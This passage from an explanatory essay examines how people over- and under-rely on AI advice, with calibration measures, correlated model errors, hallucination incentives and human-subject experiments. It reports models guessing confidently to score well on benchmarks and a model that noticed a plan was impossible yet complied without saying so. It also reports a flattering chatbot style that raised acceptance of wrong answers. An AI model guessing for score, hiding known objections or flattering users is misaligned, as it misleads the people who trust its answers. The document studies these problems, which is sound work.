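A user's calculation also leaves out what happens when many people rely on the same model. Suppose 1,000 firms ask the same question and each has a 3% chance of getting a wrong answer. If their errors are independent, about 30 firms go wrong. If they use one model that gives everyone the same answer, there is a 97% chance that none go wrong and a 3% chance that all 1,000 do. The average number of wrong answers is the same, but 1,000 simultaneous failures may do much more harm than 30 at a time. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) warns of this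 risk in fields such as healthcare and infrastructure, where several organisations may buy the same system.

Using different models reduces the problem less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Not all of these rejections were mistakes, because 20 firms with perfect judgment would all reject the same three-quarters of applicants. But if one model underrates an applicant, the next is more likely to do so too.

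### Checking one model with another

A second model can check an answer for a few cents, but it is much less useful if it makes the same errors as the first. Kim and colleagues compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. More accurate models made more similar errors, even after allowing for whether they came from the same company.

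*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. If the three are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were independent. Part of the correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

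Taking a vote among models has similar limits. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help. That seems too strong, because the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and would help someone who didn't know which was best. But the vote was far less accurate than it would have been if the models' errors were independent. The models averaged about 75% accuracy, and a majority of 15 independent models with that accuracy would be right about 98% of the time.

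Models can share common-sense errors too. In Opper's first run of the car wash question, a user who got the wrong answer from one model and then asked another of the models at random would have had a 79% chance of getting the same wrong answer.

A weak check can be worth making if it is cheap enough. Suppose a second model costs 10 cents to ask and catches 20% of the errors in the first example. It saves $1.14 on average (0.03 × 0.2 × $190), so the office manager should use it. But the answers it passes are still wrong about 2.4% of the time, which is high enough to justify her own $3 check. If she wrongly believed it caught 80% of errors, she would put the remaining failure rate at 0.6% and skip her own check.

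A more capable model may make a better checker. In experiments with two small Llama models, *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) found that having the larger one check the smaller one's answers was generally better value than having the smaller one check its own.

### Answers the user cannot judge

In a field she doesn't know, the office manager may catch very few errors. If she catches only 10% of the errors in an answer about a contract, and the other numbers stay the same, her check saves 57 cents and costs $3. By the formula, accepting the answer is cheaper than checking it herself, but paying an expert to check it may be cheaper still. Suppose the assistant is right about contracts 80% of the time and an error would cost $5,000. A lawyer who charges $300 to review and correct the answer, and who catches 95% of errors, would prevent $950 in losses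 on average.

Legal answers can be hard to judge. Manrique and colleagues found that only about half of the legal provisions that models cited in their written answers were correct. The rest were the wrong provision or did not exist. A lay reader can look up whether an article exists, but may not realise that a different one applies. The models that were best at addressing the question directly tended to give less accurate answers, so the directness of a reply is not a reason to trust it. The models had no internet access, so an assistant that can look up the law may do better.

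Some questions have no agreed right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that overreliance is harder to detect when people ask for help with life choices or ethical judgments. Someone who asks whether to leave her job cannot estimate p, because she will never find out how the other choice would have gone. She can still check the facts behind the advice, such as her notice period and how long her savings would last, and decide for herself how much each consideration matters.

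## Signs that a single answer is unreliable

If the office manager could tell which of her assistant's answers were most likely to be wrong, she could check those and accept the rest. Possible signs include the model's stated confidence, whether it repeats its answer when she asks again, whether other models give the same answer, the sources it cites and the reasoning it shows. A sign helps only if it differs between right and wrong answers. Most of these signs work best when a model is unsure. They are less useful for catching common-sense errors, because a model can recommend walking to the car wash every time without expressing doubt.

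### Measuring a model's confidence

*Model calibration* is the match between the confidence a model gives and the share of its answers that are right. If a model is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Suppose the assistant answers ten questions and states its confidence each time:

| Answers | Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared error of each answer |
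|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 90% | Right | 0.01 |
| 5 | 90% | Wrong | 0.81 |
| 6 and 7 | 60% | Right | 0.16 |
| 8 to 10 | 60% | Wrong | 0.36 |

The assistant is overconfident at both levels. It gets 80% right when it claims 90%, and 40% right when it claims 60%. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group of answers weighted by its share of the total:

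ECE = Σ (share of answers in group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Each group here contains half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

The ten squared errors add up to 2.25, so the score is 0.225. Zero is perfect on both measures.

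A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help anyone find its errors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can reach an ECE of zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. If the assistant claimed 60% confidence in each of its ten answers, its ECE would fall from 0.15 to 0, but its confidence would be the same for the four wrong answers as for the six right ones.

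The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a better measure for this purpose. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than a coin toss. The AUROC is 0.71 for the answers in the table and would be 0.5 if the assistant gave every answer a confidence of 60%.

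### Stated confidence and token probabilities

The easiest sign to obtain is the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for this estimate with each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103 (lower is better). A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random among the four options and always claiming 25% would score about 0.19, and five models did worse.

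Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367. Much of that came from overconfidence on questions about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up if someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table.

Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right. If it had claimed 82.7% confidence every time, its Brier score would have been 0.143 (0.827 × 0.173). Its actual score was lower, which is better, so its stated confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. But a quarter of the questions were designed to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. It is easier to recognise an answer to such a question as a guess than to notice that ordinary advice has left something out.

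Stated confidence can be much less useful on other tasks. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested five models on questions about tables of data. Four gave average confidence of 95% to 99%, and their confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash did substantially better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.812 (0.5 is chance). *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs for stated confidence from 0.62 to 0.85 among newer models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The lower figure is not far above chance, so users need to check how well stated confidence works for their own assistant and kind of question.

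Zhang and colleagues propose a system, XConf, that automatically adjusts a model's stated confidence using its past results. XConf keeps a record of the model's past tasks, its stated confidence on each and whether it succeeded. For each new task, XConf finds the 50 past cases closest in both task and stated confidence, and calculates how often the model was right. It then shows the model those cases, prompts it for a revised confidence, and averages that figure with the success rate.

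The office manager can keep a rough version of this record on paper. If her assistant's plans for ten errands that involved bringing something were each rated at about 90% confidence, and only six worked, she should treat the next 90% rating on such an errand as roughly 60%.

Another sign is that the model assigned a low probability to its own words. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and calculate a probability for every possible next token. A low probability for the tokens in "three months" might mean that the model is unsure of the notice period, or only that it could have written "a quarter of a year" instead. Most chat users never see these probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues note that companies do not provide them for most leading models.

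A related method called P(True) asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability it gives to "true" as the score. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* reports an AUROC for this method of 0.608 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.507, almost exactly chance, with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asking Gemini to state its confidence as a number worked far better.

### Why models guess, and which ones hold back

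These signs would matter less if models answered "I don't know" whenever they were unsure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that both training and testing discourage that answer.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to produce text like the text it has seen. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out one it hasn't learned. But in the training text, a date usually follows the words "was born on", so the model tends to give a date anyway. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their proof builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen only once in a sample estimates how likely the next item is to be new.

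Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but the usual tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing scores better on average than answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. Companies that train models to do well on such tests are in effect training them to guess.

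Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model in advance that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where *t* is the confidence it should have before answering. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The average score from answering is above zero only when p, the probability of being right, is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 95% likely to be right therefore gains 0.5 points on average by answering, and one that is 80% likely to be right loses 1 point.

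The argument shows that models have an incentive to guess, but not how much of their guessing that incentive explains. Telling a model not to guess does not reliably stop it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

Some newer models decline to answer more often. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model scores slightly higher on ordinary accuracy, but the newer one was right on 46% of the questions it answered, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

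*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test of this kind, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Wrong answers lower the score but declining to answer does not, so a model with equal numbers of right and wrong answers scores zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of the first 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13 out of 100. The October 2026 version leaves out questions that had become too easy, but the top scores are still much higher. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46.

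Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, 68%. It got about 22% wrong, if the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the scale suggests. Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to only 11% of the questions it did not get right, which works out to about 59% right and 5% wrong overall. Among answers that were clearly right or wrong, about 24% of Fable's were wrong, compared with about 7% of Carbon's. Carbon got fewer questions right, but an answer from it is better evidence on questions like these.

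These tests measure factual recall. A model may learn to decline to answer when it lacks a fact, but in the car wash question it usually has all the facts it needs. A good record of declining in such cases is therefore weak evidence that a model will detect a hidden constraint.

### Disagreement between repeated answers

A user can also ask the same question several times and see whether the answer changes. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a precise measure for detecting *confabulations*, which are wrong answers that depend on chance. For example, a model given the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right form of a protein and sometimes a different form.

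Comparing the wording of answers would exaggerate such disagreement, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of words. *Semantic entropy* measures disagreement in meaning:

1. Ask the model the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers in their main experiments.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A language model can make this judgment.
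3. Estimate the probability P of each group. The simplest way is to take its share of the answers.
4. Calculate the entropy, −Σ P × ln P. A high value means that the answers are spread over several meanings.

Suppose the tenant asks ten times about her notice period, and seven answers give three months, two give three weeks and one gives two months. The semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten were different.

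Semantic entropy groups a model's answers to the same question by meaning and measures how much they vary. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, it had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from token probabilities without the grouping and 0.698 for P(True). The grouping sometimes went wrong. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the method counted these as different answers and treated the model as uncertain.

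Checking a long answer takes an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may differ only because they cover different events. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and collected three new answers to each question. The tenant could do the same with the most important claim in a long letter.

Those results came mainly from models released in 2023. With newer models, agreement among repeated answers is not always a better sign of reliability than the model's stated confidence. In one comparison by Zhang and colleagues, agreement among ten answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.749, while the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.851. XConf did at least as well as ten repeated answers in 23 of 24 comparisons and used a tenth of the computation.

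Even a fairly informative sign leaves many errors undetected. Suppose the office manager's assistant gives 970 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and when she asks again, it changes 15 of the wrong answers and 50 of the right ones. Of the 65 answers that changed, 23% were wrong, compared with 3% of all answers, so they are well worth checking. But the 935 answers that stayed the same still include 15 errors, a failure rate of 1.6%.

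### Other models, citations and visible reasoning

If two models give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because different models often make the same mistake. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions and both wrong on 5%. Suppose also that they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those shared failures, the average Kim and colleagues found. If the models disagree, the chance that the first is wrong rises from 10% to 58%. If they agree, it falls to 3.4%. On a question like the car wash one, where most models make the same error, agreement would be much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

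Precise details are not a sign of accuracy. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different title and a year, all of them wrong. A citation is more useful because the user can check it. If the source does not exist, the model has invented at least part of its answer. If it exists but does not support the claim, the claim may still be true. If it does support the claim, it is good evidence for that claim, but not for the advice as a whole.

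Some assistants also show their reasoning, which is worth checking for objections that the conclusion ignores. On SaliTrap, the set of requests with impossible plans, GLM-5.1 often recognised that the plan was impossible but complied anyway. By Wu and colleagues' figures, a user who could see the reasoning and noticed these objections would catch about 60% of GLM-5.1's failures, but only 30% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 21% of DeepSeek R1's, because more of their failures contained no objection. An objection in the reasoning is therefore a strong warning, but finding none is little reassurance, especially with those two models.

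Flawed reasoning does not always lead to a wrong answer either. Kalai and colleagues quote DeepSeek-R1 counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" by spelling the word out. The model left out an E but correctly counted one D.

### Errors that repeat every time

Repeating a question can show that a model's answers vary, as GPT-5's did on the car wash question, but it can't reveal an error the model makes every time, such as always recommending walking. Of the 38 models that gave the same answer in all ten of Opper's repeat runs, 33 were wrong, so consistency was a poor sign of accuracy on this question.

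Semantic entropy does not help with systematic errors either, according to Farquhar and colleagues. A model's stated confidence may also not help much. Zhang and colleagues cite research suggesting that it reflects how committed the model is to its answer more than whether the answer is correct. The user has to ask a different question to expose a systematic error.

One way to check an answer is to change a single fact that should change it, as in CORE-100. If the assistant recommends walking both to wash the car and to buy a gift card, it must be wrong in one of the two cases, even if it gives the same answer each time it is asked. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that their method could be extended with rephrased and counterfactual questions.

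This method depends on the user choosing the right fact, and someone who thinks of the gift card has probably already realised that the car has to be there. The method is more useful when the user suspects that a fact matters but does not know the answer. Suppose the tenant asks whether she can leave before her lease ends, and mentions a clause that allows this under certain conditions. She can then ask again without mentioning the clause. If the assistant's answer and reasons stay the same, it has probably ignored the clause, and she should not rely on either answer.

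She can also ask what must be true for the advice to work, even if she has not spotted a problem. For the car wash, a good reply would include that the car must be there, and she can see that it is still in the driveway. This general question may correct the model less often than Jo's specific follow-up about the car did, and Li and colleagues saw little benefit from a similar instruction. Still, the list of conditions only needs to remind the user of what she already knows, and she can ignore any that do not apply.

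If she suspects a particular constraint, she can ask about it separately. Wu and colleagues' follow-up questions suggest that "Does a supermarket accept amusement-park tokens?" is easier to answer correctly than a request to calculate the change from 28 tokens. The new question should leave out the original plan and its figures. Asking it in a new conversation keeps the earlier answer from influencing the reply.

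### What to do with one minute or ten

How long a check should take depends on how much it can save. In the first errand example, 3% of plans are wrong and catching an error saves $190, so a check that caught every error would save an average of $5.70 per plan. If the user's time is worth $18 an hour, a one-minute check costs 30 cents and breaks even if it catches just over 5% of errors. A ten-minute check costs $3 and has to catch about 53%.

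With one minute, a user can do the following:

1. Picture carrying out the advice from beginning to end, including where each person and object has to be. This costs nothing and is the most direct test for a common-sense error.
2. Look through the answer, and any visible reasoning, for a condition or objection that the conclusion ignores.
3. Ask, "What has to be true for this to work?" and compare the reply with the actual situation.
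4. If the advice depends on one fact and the assistant cites a source for it, open the source and find the passage.

With ten minutes, she can add checks that take longer:

1. Start with the one-minute routine, since it may settle the matter.
2. Ask about the most important requirement on its own, in a new conversation and without the original plan.
3. Repeat the original question with one fact changed that should change the answer.
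4. Ask the original question twice more, each time in a new conversation, and compare what the answers mean rather than how they are worded.
5. Ask a model from another company without showing it the first answer. Treat disagreement as a reason to look further and agreement as weak support.
6. Spend the remaining time on independent sources for the facts that would do the most harm if they were wrong.

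If a step reveals a problem, she should resolve it before going on, because later agreement between answers would not resolve it. If a document answers the question, as the lease does for a notice period, she should read it first and skip the rest.

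## How well people tell good AI advice from bad

A routine for checking answers helps only the people who use it and act on what they find. In experiments, many people accept advice they could have recognised as wrong, and some reject advice that is right. Researchers have to measure both mistakes carefully, because someone who gives the same answer as an AI system may have reached it without the system's advice.

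### How researchers measure reliance

Many experiments use a *judge-advisor* design, which, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, comes from research on how people take advice from one another. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a typical trial had three stages:

1. The participant read a profile of someone, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rated her confidence in it.
2. She saw an AI system's prediction with a short explanation.
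3. She made a final prediction and rated her confidence again.

The first prediction shows what she would have said without the advice. A simple measure is the share of final answers that match the AI's, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the *agreement fraction*. But this share includes questions on which she and the AI agreed from the start, and it rises whether the advice she adopts is right or wrong. The *switch fraction* counts only initial disagreements, but it also rises when she adopts wrong advice.

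Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures in 2023 that solve both. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions, which come to this:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where she switches to the right answer ÷ cases where she was wrong at first and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where she keeps her right answer ÷ cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong

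A low RAIR indicates underreliance, and a low RSR indicates overreliance. Suppose the office manager and a colleague each answer 100 yes-or-no questions before seeing the assistant's answers. Each of them gets 60 right, and the assistant gets 80 right. Each person's answers match the assistant's on 60 questions (50 right and 10 wrong). Of the other 40 questions, the assistant alone is right on 30 and the person alone is right on 10.

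| | Office manager | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice (out of 30) | 28 | 22 |
| Switches to wrong advice (out of 10) | 3 | 9 |
| Agreement fraction | 91% | 91% |
| RAIR | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| RSR | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Right in the end | 85% | 73% |

If we measure reliance only by how often people agree with the assistant, the manager and the colleague rely on it equally. But the manager does better than the assistant would alone, and the colleague does worse.

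Reporting two numbers also shows which mistake a change affects. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that Schemmer and colleagues found explanations affected how people treated right advice (RAIR) but had no significant effect on how well they resisted wrong advice (RSR).

The main drawback of both measures is that participants must write down their own answer before they see the AI's advice. Few people do this when they use a chatbot, and it may make participants think harder than they usually would.

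### Shaw and Nave's experiments on "cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people consult a chatbot without answering first. They used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind easily but a little thought reveals the right one. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. As with the car wash question, people usually know everything they need to reject the tempting answer.

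The chatbot was GPT-4o with hidden instructions. It gave the right answer on some questions, chosen at random, and confidently gave the tempting wrong answer on the others, each time with a short rationale. Participants could use the chatbot or ignore it.

The first experiment had 359 participants in a university laboratory, 238 of whom had access to the chatbot. They opened it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

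Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They count it every time a participant followed a wrong answer from the chatbot. That probably overstates how often people stopped thinking, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to reach by themselves. Someone who thought of 10 cents, opened the chat and read "10 cents" would count as having surrendered. Without a record of her first answer, there is no way to tell her apart from someone who abandoned the right answer.

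The comparison with people who had no chatbot avoids this problem. Access to a chatbot that was wrong lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. If the chatbot affected only the 52.8% of cases in which people opened it, it turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27% of those cases (14.3 ÷ 52.8). This effect is serious, but much smaller than readers might infer from the 79.8% figure.

Participants with access to the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77.0 out of 100 compared with 65.3 for those without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly when it gave them more wrong answers.

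### Separating discernment from willingness to accept

*Signal detection theory* separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how ready she is to say yes. Suppose each piece of advice strikes her as more or less plausible, and she accepts it if it is plausible enough. Right advice will seem more plausible on average, but there will be some overlap. The measure d' (pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

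d' = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For Shaw and Nave's first experiment, d' is 1.45 − 0.83 = 0.62. A person who could not tell right advice from wrong would have a d' of 0, however often they accepted it.

A d' of 0.62 is low. If participants were shown one right answer and one wrong one and asked to pick the more plausible, they would pick the right one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. This percentage is the same quantity as the AUROC used to evaluate a model's confidence. The 67% is rough because it pools different people and questions and assumes that plausibility follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong advice.

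Low discernment leads people both to reject good advice and to accept bad advice. Suppose the office manager's assistant is right 95% of the time, and she follows its right and wrong answers at the rates in the experiment. Out of 1,000 answers, she would reject about 10 of the 50 wrong ones and 69 of the 950 right ones. She would redo about seven good answers for each bad one she caught, and would still accept about 40 bad ones.

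Participants' high rate of acceptance is easier to defend than their failure to pick out the wrong answers, which they could have caught with some thought. They did not know that the chatbot would be wrong about half the time, and if they expected it to be almost always right, it was reasonable to accept most of what it said.

### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

Shaw and Nave ran two more experiments to see what changes this behaviour. In the second experiment, with 485 participants, some had only 30 seconds for each question. In the third, with 450, some earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and were told after each question whether they had got it right. The d' values below are calculated from the shares Shaw and Nave report for questions on which people opened the chat.

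| Experiment and condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 |
| Third, rewards and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 |

Shaw and Nave found no significant evidence that the time limit changed how selectively people followed the chatbot, and people in both conditions of the second experiment were barely selective. The negative value therefore does not mean that people in a hurry prefer wrong advice.

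Still, even a chatbot that was wrong half the time seems to have helped people under time pressure. People with 30 seconds and no chatbot got 32.6% of questions right. Those who used the chatbot at least twice got about 42% right on average, with 71.3% when it was accurate and 12.1% when it was wrong. However, those who chose to use it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Rewards and feedback had the largest effect. Participants rejected 42.3% of wrong advice, up from 20.0%, and accepted slightly more of the right advice. Suspicion alone would have made them reject more of both. But they still followed most of the wrong advice, and got 45.5% right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a question they answered without it.

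The same participants received both the money and the feedback, so the experiment cannot show which of the two helped. The feedback would have shown participants that the chatbot made mistakes, something people using an assistant at work may not discover for weeks, if ever.

Some people resisted wrong advice better than others. Across the three experiments and a small online sample (1,372 people in all), people's accuracy depended more on whether the chatbot was right if they trusted AI more, and less if they enjoyed effortful thinking or scored higher on a short reasoning test.

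### Answering when one does not know

People who are unsure can also decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that this model nearly always got wrong.

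In the first experiment, people with access to the model declined to answer 6% of the questions, compared with 36% for people without it. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment with recorded answers. The shares were then 3% with the answers and 44% without. Showing the advice automatically instead of on request had much the same effect.

Accuracy also fell. Among participants who were not paid for accuracy, those without the model got 27.5% of the answers right and those with access to it got 9.2%. Confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

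The questions were chosen to make the model fail, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show how AI affects accuracy in general. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the same questions on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three models failed on one question but often answered the others correctly. Access to one of these models would probably have raised accuracy.

The scoring may also have widened the gap. One question asked what vehicle a character drives, and "a car" counted as correct. People could guess that without help, but those who copied the model's more specific answer, "Fiat 500", were presumably marked wrong.

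The choice of questions does allow a test of whether people stop saying "I don't know" even when the answer on offer is bad. They do, and some of them must have given up right answers for wrong ones, since otherwise accuracy could not have fallen. Marcoccia and colleagues' further claim, that sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain the result, is less certain. The tool was unreliable on these questions, but participants had no way to know this, and most had probably found chatbots fairly good at questions about films. They also faced no penalty for mistakes, so they had nothing to lose by repeating the tool's guess.

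The experiments with money are therefore more informative. Participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the second of these experiments, which reminded people of the payment at every question, people without the model declined 41% of the questions, compared with 8% for people with access. People with access got 16% right and about 76% wrong, and lost an average of about 36 cents over six questions. People without the model lost about 3 cents, so both groups would have done better to decline every question.

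Payment did make people consult the model less often, and paid participants with access to it answered more accurately than unpaid ones. But the improvement was much smaller than Shaw and Nave found when they combined rewards with feedback. One possible reason is that Marcoccia and colleagues gave no feedback. Another is that people could work out the price of a ball in Shaw and Nave's study by thinking, but couldn't work out the colour of a turtle that way in the study by Marcoccia and colleagues.

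### What people mistake for signs of accuracy

People who cannot judge an answer by its content may judge it by how it is presented. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. The difference between the two is the *calibration gap*. The *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well people's confidence and the model's confidence distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

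People generally overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. This is understandable, because a person who can write three paragraphs about a notice period has usually looked into it, whereas a language model can write that much about any subject.

People also infer confidence from speed. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (2026), Colombatto and Fleming asked participants to judge how confident a person or an AI system was in its decisions. Digital Citizen's *People may trust AI too much because it sounds confident* reports that both seemed more confident when they answered faster or the task looked easier. But participants thought the AI was more confident than the person even when the two behaved identically.

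This difference appeared in decisions about images and general knowledge, and was smaller for recognising emotions. A further experiment showed that it came from participants' existing beliefs about what people and machines can do. Someone who expects a machine to be good at a task may therefore think its answer is confident even when nothing in the answer suggests that.

People who are unsure often hesitate, so the speed of a person's answer is a reasonable cue to how sure they are. A chatbot's speed depends largely on the model, the length of the reply and how busy the company's computers are, so it is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Even so, a fast answer may seem confident and a slow one well considered. NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better* describes research in which a short delay made a chatbot seem more thoughtful and its answers more useful.

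### Warmth and the decision to check

In many experiments, participants can't look anything up, so the results could exaggerate how often people accept wrong advice in ordinary life. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or use any other source, while a browser extension recorded the web addresses they visited.

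Whether participants checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on habit. Eighty-two opened ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. There was no detectable difference in how often they checked right and wrong answers, so even the people who checked often were not focusing on the answers that needed it.

Half of the participants had a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and friendly language, while the other half saw the same answers in a neutral style. The friendly style had no significant effect on whether people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer.

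In Yazan and colleagues' study, a friendly chatbot seems to have made people readier to accept both right and wrong advice, without making them worse at telling the two apart. They conclude that warmth increases overreliance, but it raised the odds of accepting right answers (by a factor of about 1.9, just short of statistical significance) nearly as much as the odds of accepting wrong ones. The effect on wrong answers is also uncertain, because they tested many effects and warmth did not significantly lower accuracy.

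Similarly, people who trusted chatbots more accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. Familiarity with how chatbots work looked more useful, because people who had more of it did better when the chatbot was wrong and not significantly worse when it was right.

Visiting ordinary websites was not associated with higher accuracy. But Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict and took the wrong options from misleading search results, so this finding is a poor guide to easier searches. Consulting another AI system was associated with higher accuracy, mainly when the first chatbot was right. When the first chatbot was wrong, consulting a second system made no significant difference, as one would expect if different models tend to make the same mistakes.

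### Rejecting good advice

Underreliance is easier to overlook than overreliance, because people who reject good advice may never learn that it was good. The experiments that found overreliance also contain examples of underreliance. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants without rewards or feedback rejected 12.4% of the correct answers they had requested from the AI. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, some people did not follow a correct suggestion from the model.

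Yazan and colleagues found that people who rated a question as hard for the chatbot were much less likely to accept its answer, even when it was right. The researchers read this as a sign that people are poor judges of what a chatbot can do. But participants gave these ratings after answering, so some may have called a question hard because they had already decided that the chatbot was wrong.

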